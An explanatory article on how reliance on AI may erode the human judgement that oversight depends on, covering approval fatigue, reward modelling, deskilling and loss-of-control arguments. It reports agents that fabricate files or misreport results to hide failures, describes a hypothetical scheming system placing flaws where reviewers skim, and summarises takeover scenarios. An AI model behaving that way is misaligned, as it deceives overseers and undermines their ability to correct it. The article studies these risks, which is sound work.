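# Epistemic degradation and the human ability to oversee AI

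## What human oversight of AI requires

Human oversight of AI means people judging what an AI system does, noticing its faults, and correcting or stopping it. An overseer is anyone whose judgement contributes to this, such as a user, code reviewer, safety researcher, auditor or regulator. Developers and governments treat oversight as a main safeguard against AI systems that fail or misbehave, and European law requires it for high-risk uses. Some researchers fear that reliance on AI weakens the human knowledge and judgement that oversight depends on. Others expect AI to make people better overseers, or expect AI systems to become trustworthy enough to take over part of the judging.

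*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. An overseer can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it.

### Three jobs in one approval

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a code editor. Suppose an engineer asks one to rewrite the part of a company's software that handles refunds. Three hours later, the agent returns a change of several thousand lines, a summary of its work and a note that every test passes. Company rules require the engineer to approve the change before it goes live.

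Approvals of this kind are now routine at the companies that build AI. At Anthropic, the team behind the coding agent Claude Code leaves roughly 90% of its code to Claude, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). One change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

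The engineer's most basic job is to judge the output, such as whether the code pays the right refunds to the right people. This takes knowledge of the programming language and of how refunds should work, because passing tests cover only the cases somebody thought to test. It also takes attention and time. According to Gaube and colleagues, success at catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how able the overseer is to spot them, and how well the available interventions work. Agents make all of this harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that an agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than a person can read them, and often stops to ask for permission. Users who face a long run of such requests stop looking closely at what they approve, a pattern called approval fatigue.

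A system with the wrong aims can still produce good code. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. An agent that has learned in training to seek approval will write sound refund code when that is the easiest way to win approval, and may cover up a failed step when that is easier. Scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of such aims, is narrower and more worrying. A scheming agent might behave well on this change because it expects a check.

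If the refund code is fine, reading it more carefully would not expose either problem. The overseer needs other evidence, such as raw logs to compare with the agent's own summary, or tests of how the agent behaves when nobody seems to be watching. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that could not complete a task hid the failure by giving unsupported results, substituting other sources for missing ones, or fabricating files. A reviewer could catch this by comparing the agent's account with the record of its actions, but not by reading the account alone. Some patterns appear only across thousands of tasks, so the engineer reviewing a single refund change would not see them. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from what they call systemic oversight, in which developers monitor a system's behaviour in the aggregate.

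Somebody also decided beforehand that the agent was safe enough to work on live software. A safety assessment is an overall judgement of how likely an AI system is to be safe, together with the evidence for that judgement. The person who has to accept or reject the assessment may never read any of the system's code, so they need independent evidence, meaning evidence that does not come solely from the developer or from the AI system being assessed.

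Such evidence is hard to get and even harder to share. In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used access to Anthropic's internal material to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides remained unsure how to put it together. Outside readers therefore get a verdict from people who saw the evidence, along with a description of what is missing, and have to decide how far to trust them. This is much better than having only the developer's word, but readers still can't repeat the assessment themselves.

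None of these three jobs is useful if the overseer lacks the power to act. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no means to prevent. An engineer who would miss a release date by refusing the refund change is close to that position. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an overseer with real power. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a system tries things and a score strengthens whatever worked) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Even there, a restriction had only a partial effect: when OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure environments in August, the computing power going to models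 of that class fell by 59.2% in a week, but extra work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

### How approvals enter training

People's judgements do more than let a piece of work through or hold it back. They also help to make the next model, chiefly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its standard form, a developer shows people two answers to the same request and asks which is better. From many such choices the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts what people will prefer:

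P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The more A's score exceeds B's, the closer the predicted probability is to 1. The developer then trains the AI system to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. People never see most of these answers. The reward model scores them instead, based on what it learned from people's judgments, both good and mistaken.

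Mistakes that raters share can do more harm than random ones because they can reverse the training signal instead of just weakening it. Suppose careful raters prefer a sound answer to a fluent but faulty one 90% of the time, so the formula scores the sound answer 2.2 points higher. If half the raters stop reading and choose at random, the sound answer wins 70% of the comparisons and its lead shrinks to about 0.85. Training then pushes more weakly, but still in the right direction. If the raters instead share a taste for fluency and choose the faulty answer 60% of the time, that answer leads by about 0.4, and training will produce more answers like it.

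Mitchell and colleagues extend the worry from paid raters to everyday users. Developers also evaluate deployed agents by how often they complete tasks and how often users object. A tired overseer approves quickly, and if the developer counts each approval as a success, the system can come to favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next overseer's work harder. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever users approve actions that are wrong or poorly scrutinised, because approvals are easy to count and correct, well-scrutinised actions are not. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop a potential one. They base their case on the mechanism and on related findings about flattering chatbots, and do not measure the loop in a working agent.

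Human preference is also only one source of training signal. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a computer can check, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. Mitchell and colleagues note a shift towards AI-generated feedback. Human judgement matters most for tasks that can't be checked automatically. These include the hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

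### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The problem with asking people to watch a capable machine is much older than AI agents. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of automation", which Mitchell and colleagues take as their starting point, described it in industrial processes. Designers automate the routine part of a job and leave the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. But failures are the difficult cases, and the operator no longer does the routine work that kept them in practice.

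An operator who runs a chemical plant by hand learns from years of small adjustments how the plant responds, and knows its current state from having put it there. After the plant is automated, both kinds of knowledge fade. When the controller fails, the operator has to take over in the middle of a fault, with little recent practice and only a rough idea of what the controller has been doing for the past hour. Making the controller more reliable gives the operator even fewer chances to practise, which leaves them less prepared to take over when it does fail.

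The refund engineer is in a similar position. The agent handles the changes that once taught engineers how the refund system fits together, and it hands back the ones it could not manage. Mitchell and colleagues summarize this problem as "oversight degrades the overseer" and argue that agents make it worse than older automation did. A plant has known safe ranges for temperature and pressure, but a long piece of code or prose often has no single correct version to compare it with, and the agent's explanation of its choices may not reflect how it actually made them.

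Bainbridge argues that automation tends to erode operators' skills by depriving them of practice. Organisations can counteract this, as airlines do when they have pilots practise emergencies in simulators. How much skill people lose by working with AI has to be measured experimentally.

### How much there is to check

The pressure on overseers depends on how much work AI systems do and how long each task is. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known measure of task length, METR's time horizon. The researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and worked out how a model's chance of success falls as the time people take rises. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

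In March 2025 the best models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about 50 minutes, and the task length they could handle at that rate had been doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks. Half of the attempts at that length still fail. METR's tasks have checkable answers, so a program can identify the failures. In ordinary work a person often has to find them, now in work that would take a skilled person days to do.

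The exact number of hours should be treated with some caution. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses as its human baseline someone like a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project, and its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The growth rate seems more certain than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error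 in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

Results on real work are lower. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported in November that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of finished models. Earlier in the year, by OpenAI's own count, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. AI similarly lags on METR's tasks that call for judgement. METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations they scored to be useful, Newsroom America reports, although the newest models had risen in a year from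 "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". So people still contribute a great deal, and much of it is the steering and judging that oversight consists of.

The volume of AI work has grown as fast as its length. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced in January that AI wrote all of his code, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*. These percentages are only a loose guide to how much of the engineering AI has taken over. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* notes that the share depends on what is counted, such as whether throwaway scripts are included, and that nobody knows how to convert it into a gain in engineers' speed.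 The share matters more directly for oversight, because no human came to understand that part of the code by writing it.

It is no longer practical for people to read everything their AI agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and employees responded by building tools to keep track of the agents. OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August. At that ratio, a researcher who spent one minute checking every three minutes of agent work would have no time for anything else. Heavy use of agents is also spreading beyond the laboratories. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues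 found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of users of OpenAI's agent Codex manage three or more agents simultaneously at some point each week. The share of individual users who hand over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

### Loss of control and epistemic degradation

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems whose actions matter greatly. A faulty refund change is not loss of control, and neither is a serious incident that people stop, such as the one at OpenAI in July. The definition covers any cause, such as a system resisting correction or a society depending on a system so heavily that people could not switch it off without serious harm.

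Epistemic degradation is a decline in the ability of people or institutions to form accurate beliefs and judge claims. For example, an engineer might miss a flaw in refund code that they once would have spotted. One cause is deskilling, in which people lose a skill or never gain it because a machine does the work. An institution can decline even if its members remain as capable as before, for example when a regulator loses access to independent evidence and has to rely on what developers choose to show it.

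Reviewers can fall behind without getting worse at reviewing. An engineer who reads code as well as in 2024 now has more of it to review, in longer pieces, and so checks a smaller fraction. METR's time horizons and the laboratories' code figures measure that growth in the work, but they do not measure whether reviewers' judgement has declined. The distinction matters because a company with too much to check can hire more reviewers or buy better tools, but it can hire good reviewers only while people are still learning how to review.

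## The argument that lost judgement leads to lost control

If AI does the work on which people used to learn, companies may eventually run short of people who can check it. Some researchers take this worry further and argue that people could lose control of AI as a result. Different authors defend different steps of the argument, which runs like this when put together:

1. People keep control of AI systems by judging what the systems do, so control depends on human judgement.
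2. Using AI reduces overseers' practice and attention, and it reduces the supply of new experts.
3. AI outputs meanwhile become harder to judge.
4. Misalignment therefore goes unnoticed.
5. By the time people do notice it, they rely on the systems so heavily that correcting them costs too much.

The second and third premises are empirical, and experiments can test large parts of them. The first is mostly conceptual. Nobody can deliberately correct a system without some way of telling that it has gone wrong, but this shows only that control needs some source of judgement. People can still dispute whether that judgement has to be human, and how much AI help a person can take and still be the one judging. The fourth premise follows from the second and third only if we add two empirical claims: that some systems are misaligned, and that nothing else, such as an automated test or a second AI system,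 catches them.

The fifth is a prediction about economics and politics, and the argument depends heavily on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, counts a situation as loss of control only if regaining control would also be extremely costly or impossible. Misalignment that people overlook for a year and then fix easily would not qualify. The review also separates active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, which comes from relying on AI too much. The argument connects the two because a misaligned system can more easily get past overseers who rely too much on AI. Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is.

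### Earlier versions

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "enfeeblement" for the danger that people hand more and more work to AI and gradually lose the know-how to maintain their own civilisation. They would become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", a phrase quoted in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026).

In *What failure looks like* (2019), an influential essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how people can lose control without forgetting anything, unlike Russell's passengers, who have forgotten how to run the ship. He observes that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and a system trained to reduce reports may learn to suppress complaints. In his scenario, people at first spot such problems and improve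 the measures. As the world grows more complex, the problems become too hard for people to spot by reasoning, and that job also goes to systems trained by trial and error. Christiano thinks there may never be a point when people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really will be getting richer.

The essay's second half is about AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. To suppress it, people need what Christiano calls an "epistemic advantage", meaning that whoever looks for bad behaviour must out-think the system hiding it. Once AI systems reason better than humans, the detectors have to be AI systems too, and they may also come to seek influence. In one of Christiano's endings, military leaders issue an order and their automated forces ignore it. The leaders keep their nominal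 authority, but any attempt to restore control may run into the same problem.

This version depends much more on the third premise than on the second. It could still be right even if AI never weakened anyone's skills, and keeping people in practice would not be enough to answer it.

Christiano later added detail on oversight and the difficulty of reversal. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said people would eventually be unable to roll back the changes, because nearly all of the "people" doing anything in the world by then would not want them to. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains. Developers then train AI systems on the results of the systems' decisions, since people lack the time or knowledge to assess the decisions themselves, and AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems.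 Christiano does not think this is bad in itself. Most people already depend on warehouses and data centres they don't understand, and his hopeful scenarios also have good AI keeping bad AI in check. On his account, people's ignorance leaves them exposed if many AI systems turn out to be misaligned at the same time, but it does not cause the misalignment.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, made an early explicit link between declining human abilities and unnoticed misalignment. They suggested that if AI weakened the decision-making of people and institutions, society might mismanage its hazardous technologies, and developers would be more likely to deploy a powerful system without recognising that it was misaligned. They classed such enfeeblement as a social condition that makes other disasters more likely. Others have since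 developed this idea into a rival to the argument set out here. Critch and Krueger also wanted society to track measures such as attention span, numeracy and working memory to detect a widespread decline.

### Why checking could get worse as AI gets better

Mitchell and colleagues defend the second premise in detail. Catching an agent's mistakes takes slow, deliberate reasoning. Routine approvals encourage quick, habitual reasoning, and people do not easily switch between the two mid-task, so they fall back on shortcuts. In studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual parts of a program. Other users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. The user of an agent also has conflicting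 roles. The refund engineer, for example, wants the change to go live but also has to inspect it.

The damage may be greatest for people who are still learning. Mitchell and colleagues worry that someone who learns a task with an agent may never acquire the basic skills that an expert needs. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) similarly argues that if AI does all the basic scanning for weaknesses and all the reading of logs, the computer security industry loses the junior work in which its senior experts used to learn. In 1983, Bainbridge reported concern that automated plants relied on monitoring by former manual operators, whose skills later operators could not be expected to have.

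Experienced people need practice too. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of drafting them. The lawyer may eventually lose the feel for when a contract is missing a clause it needs. The article's general claim is Bainbridge's irony applied to AI, but it adds that each improvement in the AI also raises the standard an overseer has to meet.

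Outputs also become harder to judge for reasons unrelated to the overseer's skill. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent often consists of several models, such as one that plans, one that acts and one that evaluates, and that important information can get lost between them before a person sees anything. An early mistake can then spread through all the later steps. They also cite a finding that training models to reason better made them more likely to invent a tool or misreport what a tool returned.

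*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) groups high volume, approval fatigue and loss of skill under the term "oversight saturation". All three can be present long before a serious failure gets past overseers. If so, a clean safety record is weak evidence that oversight is working, and the argument is hard to test because a long run without incidents is consistent with it. Direct tests of what overseers can still catch would be more informative.

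One objection is that people have lost skills to machines before and been better off. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) accepts this for calculators. Losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and the stakes of an error are usually low. But language models may weaken reasoning, writing and judgement all together, and they are not yet reliable across all of these. The point about reliability gets weaker as models improve, so those who think the danger remains even with very accurate AI need a reason other than unreliability.

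### The capability–comprehension gap

In the position paper *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) use the term "capability–comprehension gap" for a situation in which people's performance with AI improves while their own understanding of the task gets worse.

On their account, experts come to understand a task by building solutions to it. They decide which assumptions matter, look for missing evidence and work out how the solution could fail. When an AI system delivers a finished result, they skip the intermediate stages where somebody would have asked an awkward question. People then stop checking once an answer sounds right, rather than once they have tested it. Unverified assumptions build up, and Lin and colleagues call this cognitive debt. The refund engineer might approve forty good changes in a row and then, when the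 forty-first goes wrong, be unable to explain why the system handles gift cards separately.

All of this can happen even if the AI makes few mistakes. Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse abruptly because, when failures are rare, overseers have few chances to discover how much they have forgotten. The AI normally makes up for whatever its overseer no longer understands, but in an emergency the overseer has to work out which assumption failed and may be unable to.

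They call the minimum understanding that an overseer must keep the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It varies with the role and has three parts:

- **Verification:** finding errors in an output that looks plausible.
- **Reconstruction:** rebuilding the reasoning behind an output without the AI's help, and under time pressure.
- **Boundary awareness:** recognising when a task has gone beyond safe limits and needs to stop.

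Strength in one part cannot make up for weakness in another. An engineer who quickly sees that refunds are failing still cannot repair the code without understanding how it works.

The second premise has to claim that overseers fall below this threshold, not just that they lose some skill. An overseer can lose some skill and stay above it, because Lin and colleagues do not think overseers have to keep all of their ability to do a task by hand. A developer can forget the details of a programming language and still be a good overseer, provided they know what must always hold (such as that no refund exceeds the original payment) and how the system could fail. The problem also differs from automation bias, which describes how people behave when they make a decision. Somebody can be properly sceptical of AI today and, over several years, lose the understanding they need to act on that scepticism.

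The claim that oversight fails suddenly is the least secure part of the account. Lin and colleagues suggest ways of testing whether an overseer is above the threshold, such as planting bugs for engineers to diagnose without AI, but they do not measure where any threshold lies. Whether the failure is sudden or gradual matters because a gradual decline would show up as a rising number of small failures and give organisations time to respond.

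### How misalignment could escape notice

A bug that a reviewer misses is not necessarily a sign of misalignment. Mitchell and colleagues connect the two through the loop by which hasty approvals feed back into training. They describe this as a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Reward hacking usually exploits a flaw in the scoring program, but here it exploits a flaw in the human reviewer, who becomes "the exploitable part of the reward channel".

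The loop would link the second and third premises, because weaker judgement and outputs that are harder to judge would reinforce each other. An agent might also learn which failures people tend to catch. Mitchell and colleagues point out that if it can predict what an overseer is unlikely to inspect, it can choose its plans, explanations or timing to avoid detection. Christiano describes the same problem in training. When people catch a system misbehaving and penalise it, the system may learn to stop misbehaving, or it may learn to avoid only the misbehaviour that people detect. Both would earn the same reward, and Christiano says it is unclear which one training produces.

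The loop's strength depends on how much training still relies on human approval. Mitchell and colleagues see the shift towards AI feedback as a further problem, because it leaves human feedback less able to correct a model. But it also weakens their loop, because an AI rater does not get tired, although it may have blind spots of its own.

They also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but say that an explanation can itself be wrong, and that reading it critically takes the abilities they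 think AI use weakens. The third is that better alignment will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has shown this to be possible, and that training on the preferences of poor judges will not achieve it.

The reply about alignment is sound as a warning against giving up oversight now, but it does not show that alignment will improve more slowly than oversight declines, which the argument also depends on. Mitchell and colleagues do not think the decline is inevitable, and much of their paper is about how to prevent it through better design, training and working conditions.

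### How reliance makes correction costly

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) say they think society could reach a point where it is practically impossible to reverse its dependence on AI, even though the risks have become obvious. In their account, enfeeblement begins with small decisions to let AI handle a task, each sensible by itself. As people's abilities fade, they depend on AI more, and their abilities fade further. They may lose both the skill that AI advice replaced and the ability to recognise when that advice is inappropriate. Meanwhile, companies and public bodies automate their decisions under competitive pressure, so individuals also lose the officials and professionals who used to exercise judgement on their behalf.

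Competition makes it hard for anyone to step out of this process alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies that have to let AI guide their decisions because they would otherwise fall behind rivals that do. No one intends to give up authority, and each step saves time or money. Critch and Krueger add that a government might find it politically impossible to switch off a malfunctioning system that the food supply depends on.

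Switching the system off would not restore the human expertise and judgement that the organisation lost by adopting it, either. *AI Debris* (2026) calls this lost expertise and judgement "capability debris". Managers often assume that it will return, but the organisation may be short of skilled staff, may have lost knowledge that nobody wrote down, and may no longer trust its own people's decisions.

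*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the result as a loss of effective control that leaves formal authority in place. An organisation may still have the legal right and the physical means to shut a system down, but no workable way of operating without it. On a smaller scale, an approval is largely a formality if the reviewer lacks the evidence, time or authority to do anything but approve. The World Economic Forum article makes a similar point about European law, which can guarantee that a person is able to intervene but not that they can tell when to.

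Sienicki and Sienicki are more cautious than most who make the argument. They write the gap between capability and control as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI stands for what AI systems can do that matters and C_control for people's capacity to evaluate, monitor, limit and interrupt them. Nobody has a common scale for the two, so the formula serves only to organise the question. Even with a scale, a widening gap would not show that people had lost control, because existing safeguards might still have a margin to spare. A gap that stayed the same could already be too wide. They also think organisations can keep correction affordable by maintaining independent fallback systems, keeping human expertise and rehearsing the switch.

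Whether correction becomes too costly will depend heavily on how the AI is used. OpenAI's two-week pause in training in July 2026 shows that a leading developer could still afford to stop part of its work. A hospital or payment network that had to stop an AI system in daily use could face much higher costs.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much the decline in checking has to outweigh. If an AI system produces N outputs, a share f of them are seriously flawed, and reviewers catch a share c of the flawed ones, the number that slip through is

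missed = N × f × (1 − c)

Suppose that at first the system produces 1,000 outputs, 1% have serious flaws, and reviewers catch 90% of those. Ten outputs are flawed and reviewers miss one. The table below changes these numbers, which are invented for illustration, one at a time.

| Situation | Outputs | Flawed | Caught | Slip through | Slip through per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
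| More output | 10,000 | 1% | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| More output, worse checking | 10,000 | 1% | 60% | 40 | 4 |
| More output, worse checking, better AI | 10,000 | 0.1% | 60% | 4 | 0.4 |

In the third row, 40 serious flaws get through, 30 of them because checking has worsened. In the last row, the reviewers are just as poor, but the AI makes a tenth as many serious mistakes and only four get through. Outputs are then safer on average than at the start, even though checking is worse. The argument therefore holds only if checking worsens faster than AI reliability improves. Reviewers in this example miss four times as many flaws as before, and a flaw rate of 0.25% would be enough to cancel that out.

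Keeping the total at one would be much harder, because there are also ten times as many outputs. The flaw rate would have to fall to 0.025%. The rate per output is probably the better measure for wrongly paid refunds, since each output also brings some benefit, but the total matters more for a failure that nobody could recover from.

The flaw rate and the catch rate are unlikely to change independently. As AI improves, its obvious mistakes tend to disappear first, so the remaining ones are harder to spot. Reviewers might then catch 60% of mistakes instead of 90% without having lost any skill. A falling catch rate alone therefore does not show that people's judgement has declined. To find out, researchers would need to give reviewers the same test cases over time.

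Misalignment also changes the calculation, at first in the reviewers' favour. Suppose the ten flaws in the last row all come from the same misaligned tendency, and reviewers have an independent 60% chance of catching each one. The chance that they miss all ten is about 1 in 10,000. One catch could expose the whole problem, but not if reviewers treat the flaw as an ordinary bug, correct the code and move on.

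A scheming system would concentrate its failures where reviewers were least likely to catch them. The 60% catch rate might be an average of 90% on the half of the outputs that reviewers read closely and 30% on the half they skim. If flaws occurred at random, 40% would get through. If the system could tell which outputs reviewers skim and put its flaws there, 70% would get through, and if it found a type of output that nobody inspects, all of them would. It might also behave perfectly 9,999 times and fail once, when failure would do the most damage, and its measured flaw rate would still be only 0.01%.

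Checks that the system cannot predict would help, but they could still miss rare failures. Suppose reviewers examine a random 5% of outputs and find every flaw in them. They would have about a 40% chance of catching a system that fails ten times, and a 5% chance of catching one that fails once.

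## Epistemic decline as a multiplier of other risks or a catastrophe in itself

The calculations above assume that an AI system has a flaw or a hidden aim that reviewers could miss. Weaker human judgement could do great harm even if AI systems have neither. For example, a health ministry that can no longer tell real outbreak reports from invented ones will respond badly to an epidemic, however well its AI systems behave.

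Cases like this motivate two alternatives to the direct path, the argument that people will lose control of AI if they lose their judgement. The multiplier view holds that epistemic degradation makes pandemics, wars and AI misuse more likely to end in catastrophe, but is not a catastrophe itself. The standalone view holds that it is a catastrophe for a society to lose the ability to find out what is true, even if its AI systems do exactly what people ask.

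### Why poor judgement could make every danger worse

The multiplier view borrows an idea from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose book *The Precipice* is about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. Researchers usually study these risks one at a time, such as those from asteroids or engineered viruses, but Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that some conditions affect all of them. These "risk factors" may not be existential risks themselves, but they raise the total. Ord's main example is war between great powers. If it could be ruled out for the coming century, perhaps a tenth of the existential risk would disappear, so a total of 10% would fall to 9%. Applying the same test to epistemic decline would mean estimating how much risk would disappear if people and institutions kept their present ability to form accurate beliefs.

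Ord does not discuss epistemic decline in the interview, but one of his points helps explain why it might be a large risk factor. People normally learn to manage technology by trial and error. Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards, so avoiding one depends on the best available evidence and careful reasoning about something that has never happened. A society with poor judgement is therefore much less able to handle existential risks than dangers that allow a second attempt.

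Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, apply this kind of thinking to AI. The thirty researchers describe three mechanisms by which AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well:

- **Persuasion and manipulation:** people use AI to mislead others, or an AI system misleads its users without anyone intending it, for example by flattering them.
- **Cognitive offloading:** people hand their thinking to AI, to an extent that earlier technologies did not allow, and may get worse at it.
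- **Feedback loops:** people and AI systems learn from each other's output, which narrows the range of ideas that both draw on.

These three mechanisms could combine in an outbreak. Suppose a new virus appears in a port city, and a hostile group uses AI to spread convincing stories that the vaccine causes the disease. Local epidemiologists, who have relied on AI forecasts for years, fail to notice that the forecasting system is treating the virus as ordinary flu. An early, mistaken estimate of the death rate gets into one AI-written summary. Other systems repeat it, and by evening officials have seen the same number in ten apparently separate places. Because the epidemiologists are out of practice, they are less likely to catch the bad estimate. After officials publish it and have to withdraw it, the stories about the vaccine become easier to believe. Yang and colleagues expect the mechanisms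 to amplify one another in this general way.

No AI system in the example is misaligned. The forecasting system makes an ordinary error, and the system that writes the vaccine stories follows its instructions. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a similar loop in finance, in which an AI agent writes a report on market sentiment and other AI systems absorb it and spread it further. In this way, agents could contaminate the sources that people and machines use to establish facts.

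Offloading is the mechanism closest to the deskilling of overseers. The other two could leave a country badly misinformed even if its code reviewers and safety researchers kept their skills. This is one reason Yang and colleagues look beyond the direct path and conclude that humanity's ability to handle "AI and non-AI risks alike" may depend on how well its institutions withstand such pressures. They cite emerging evidence for the three mechanisms, but this broader conclusion needs separate evidence. For example, an experiment showing that a chatbot changes people's minds does not show that a health agency would respond more slowly to an outbreak as a result.

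Epistemic decline could also worsen the risk of extreme concentration of power. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described this risk in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. In one of her scenarios, the United States still holds elections, but political parties choose their candidates using biased AI systems run by large technology companies. The AI systems are loyal to very few people, and a small group decides foreign policy and investment while voters get generous handouts and are fairly content. Hadshar worries that people who can't make sense of events won't notice that they are losing power until they are too weak economically to resist.

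Qureshi asked why people wouldn't distrust what AI told them about the powerful. Hadshar agreed that a very bad information environment might protect people, because they would stop using AI. A moderately bad one could be more dangerous, since AI would remain too useful to give up. If so, a country could be in most danger while its AI systems still seemed fairly reliable.

It may help to treat epistemic decline as a vulnerability rather than a hazard such as a virus. In a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Liu, Lauta and Maas sort vulnerabilities by origin. Some come from human nature or humanity's place in the universe, and others from failing to act, from acting badly or from deliberate design. Epistemic decline could arise in any of the last three ways. For example, a school system might never adapt to AI, an agency might replace its analysts to save money, or a government might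 flood its own citizens with invented news. Teaching critical thinking would do little to stop the government, which courts and journalists would have to expose.

Almost everyone would agree that a badly informed society handles emergencies worse, but it is hard to say how much worse. Poverty and corruption also weaken the response to almost everything, and until somebody estimates the effect of poor information, a government can't use the multiplier view to decide whether to spend its next million on vaccines or on better sources of information.

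### Catastrophe with obedient AI

*A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in* describes an imagined society in 2028 that has broadly succeeded at alignment. Americans consult different AI reasoning systems according to their politics. Many on the right use DR-MAGA, the far left prefers DR-JUSTICE, and people in the middle often use DR-INTELLECT, which has the biases of a fairly ordinary citizen. The author fears that beliefs could harden in cycles that AI systems oversee, perhaps within about thirty years. The sketch is admittedly very rough, and its author expects the real future to be a mixture of good and bad. But it illustrates how a system could serve its users faithfully and still make it harder for them to discover that they are wrong.

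Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give a far more developed account of disaster without misbehaving AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen it disappear. For more than a century, about 60% of American economic output has gone to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments would have much less reason to keep people educated, prosperous or content.

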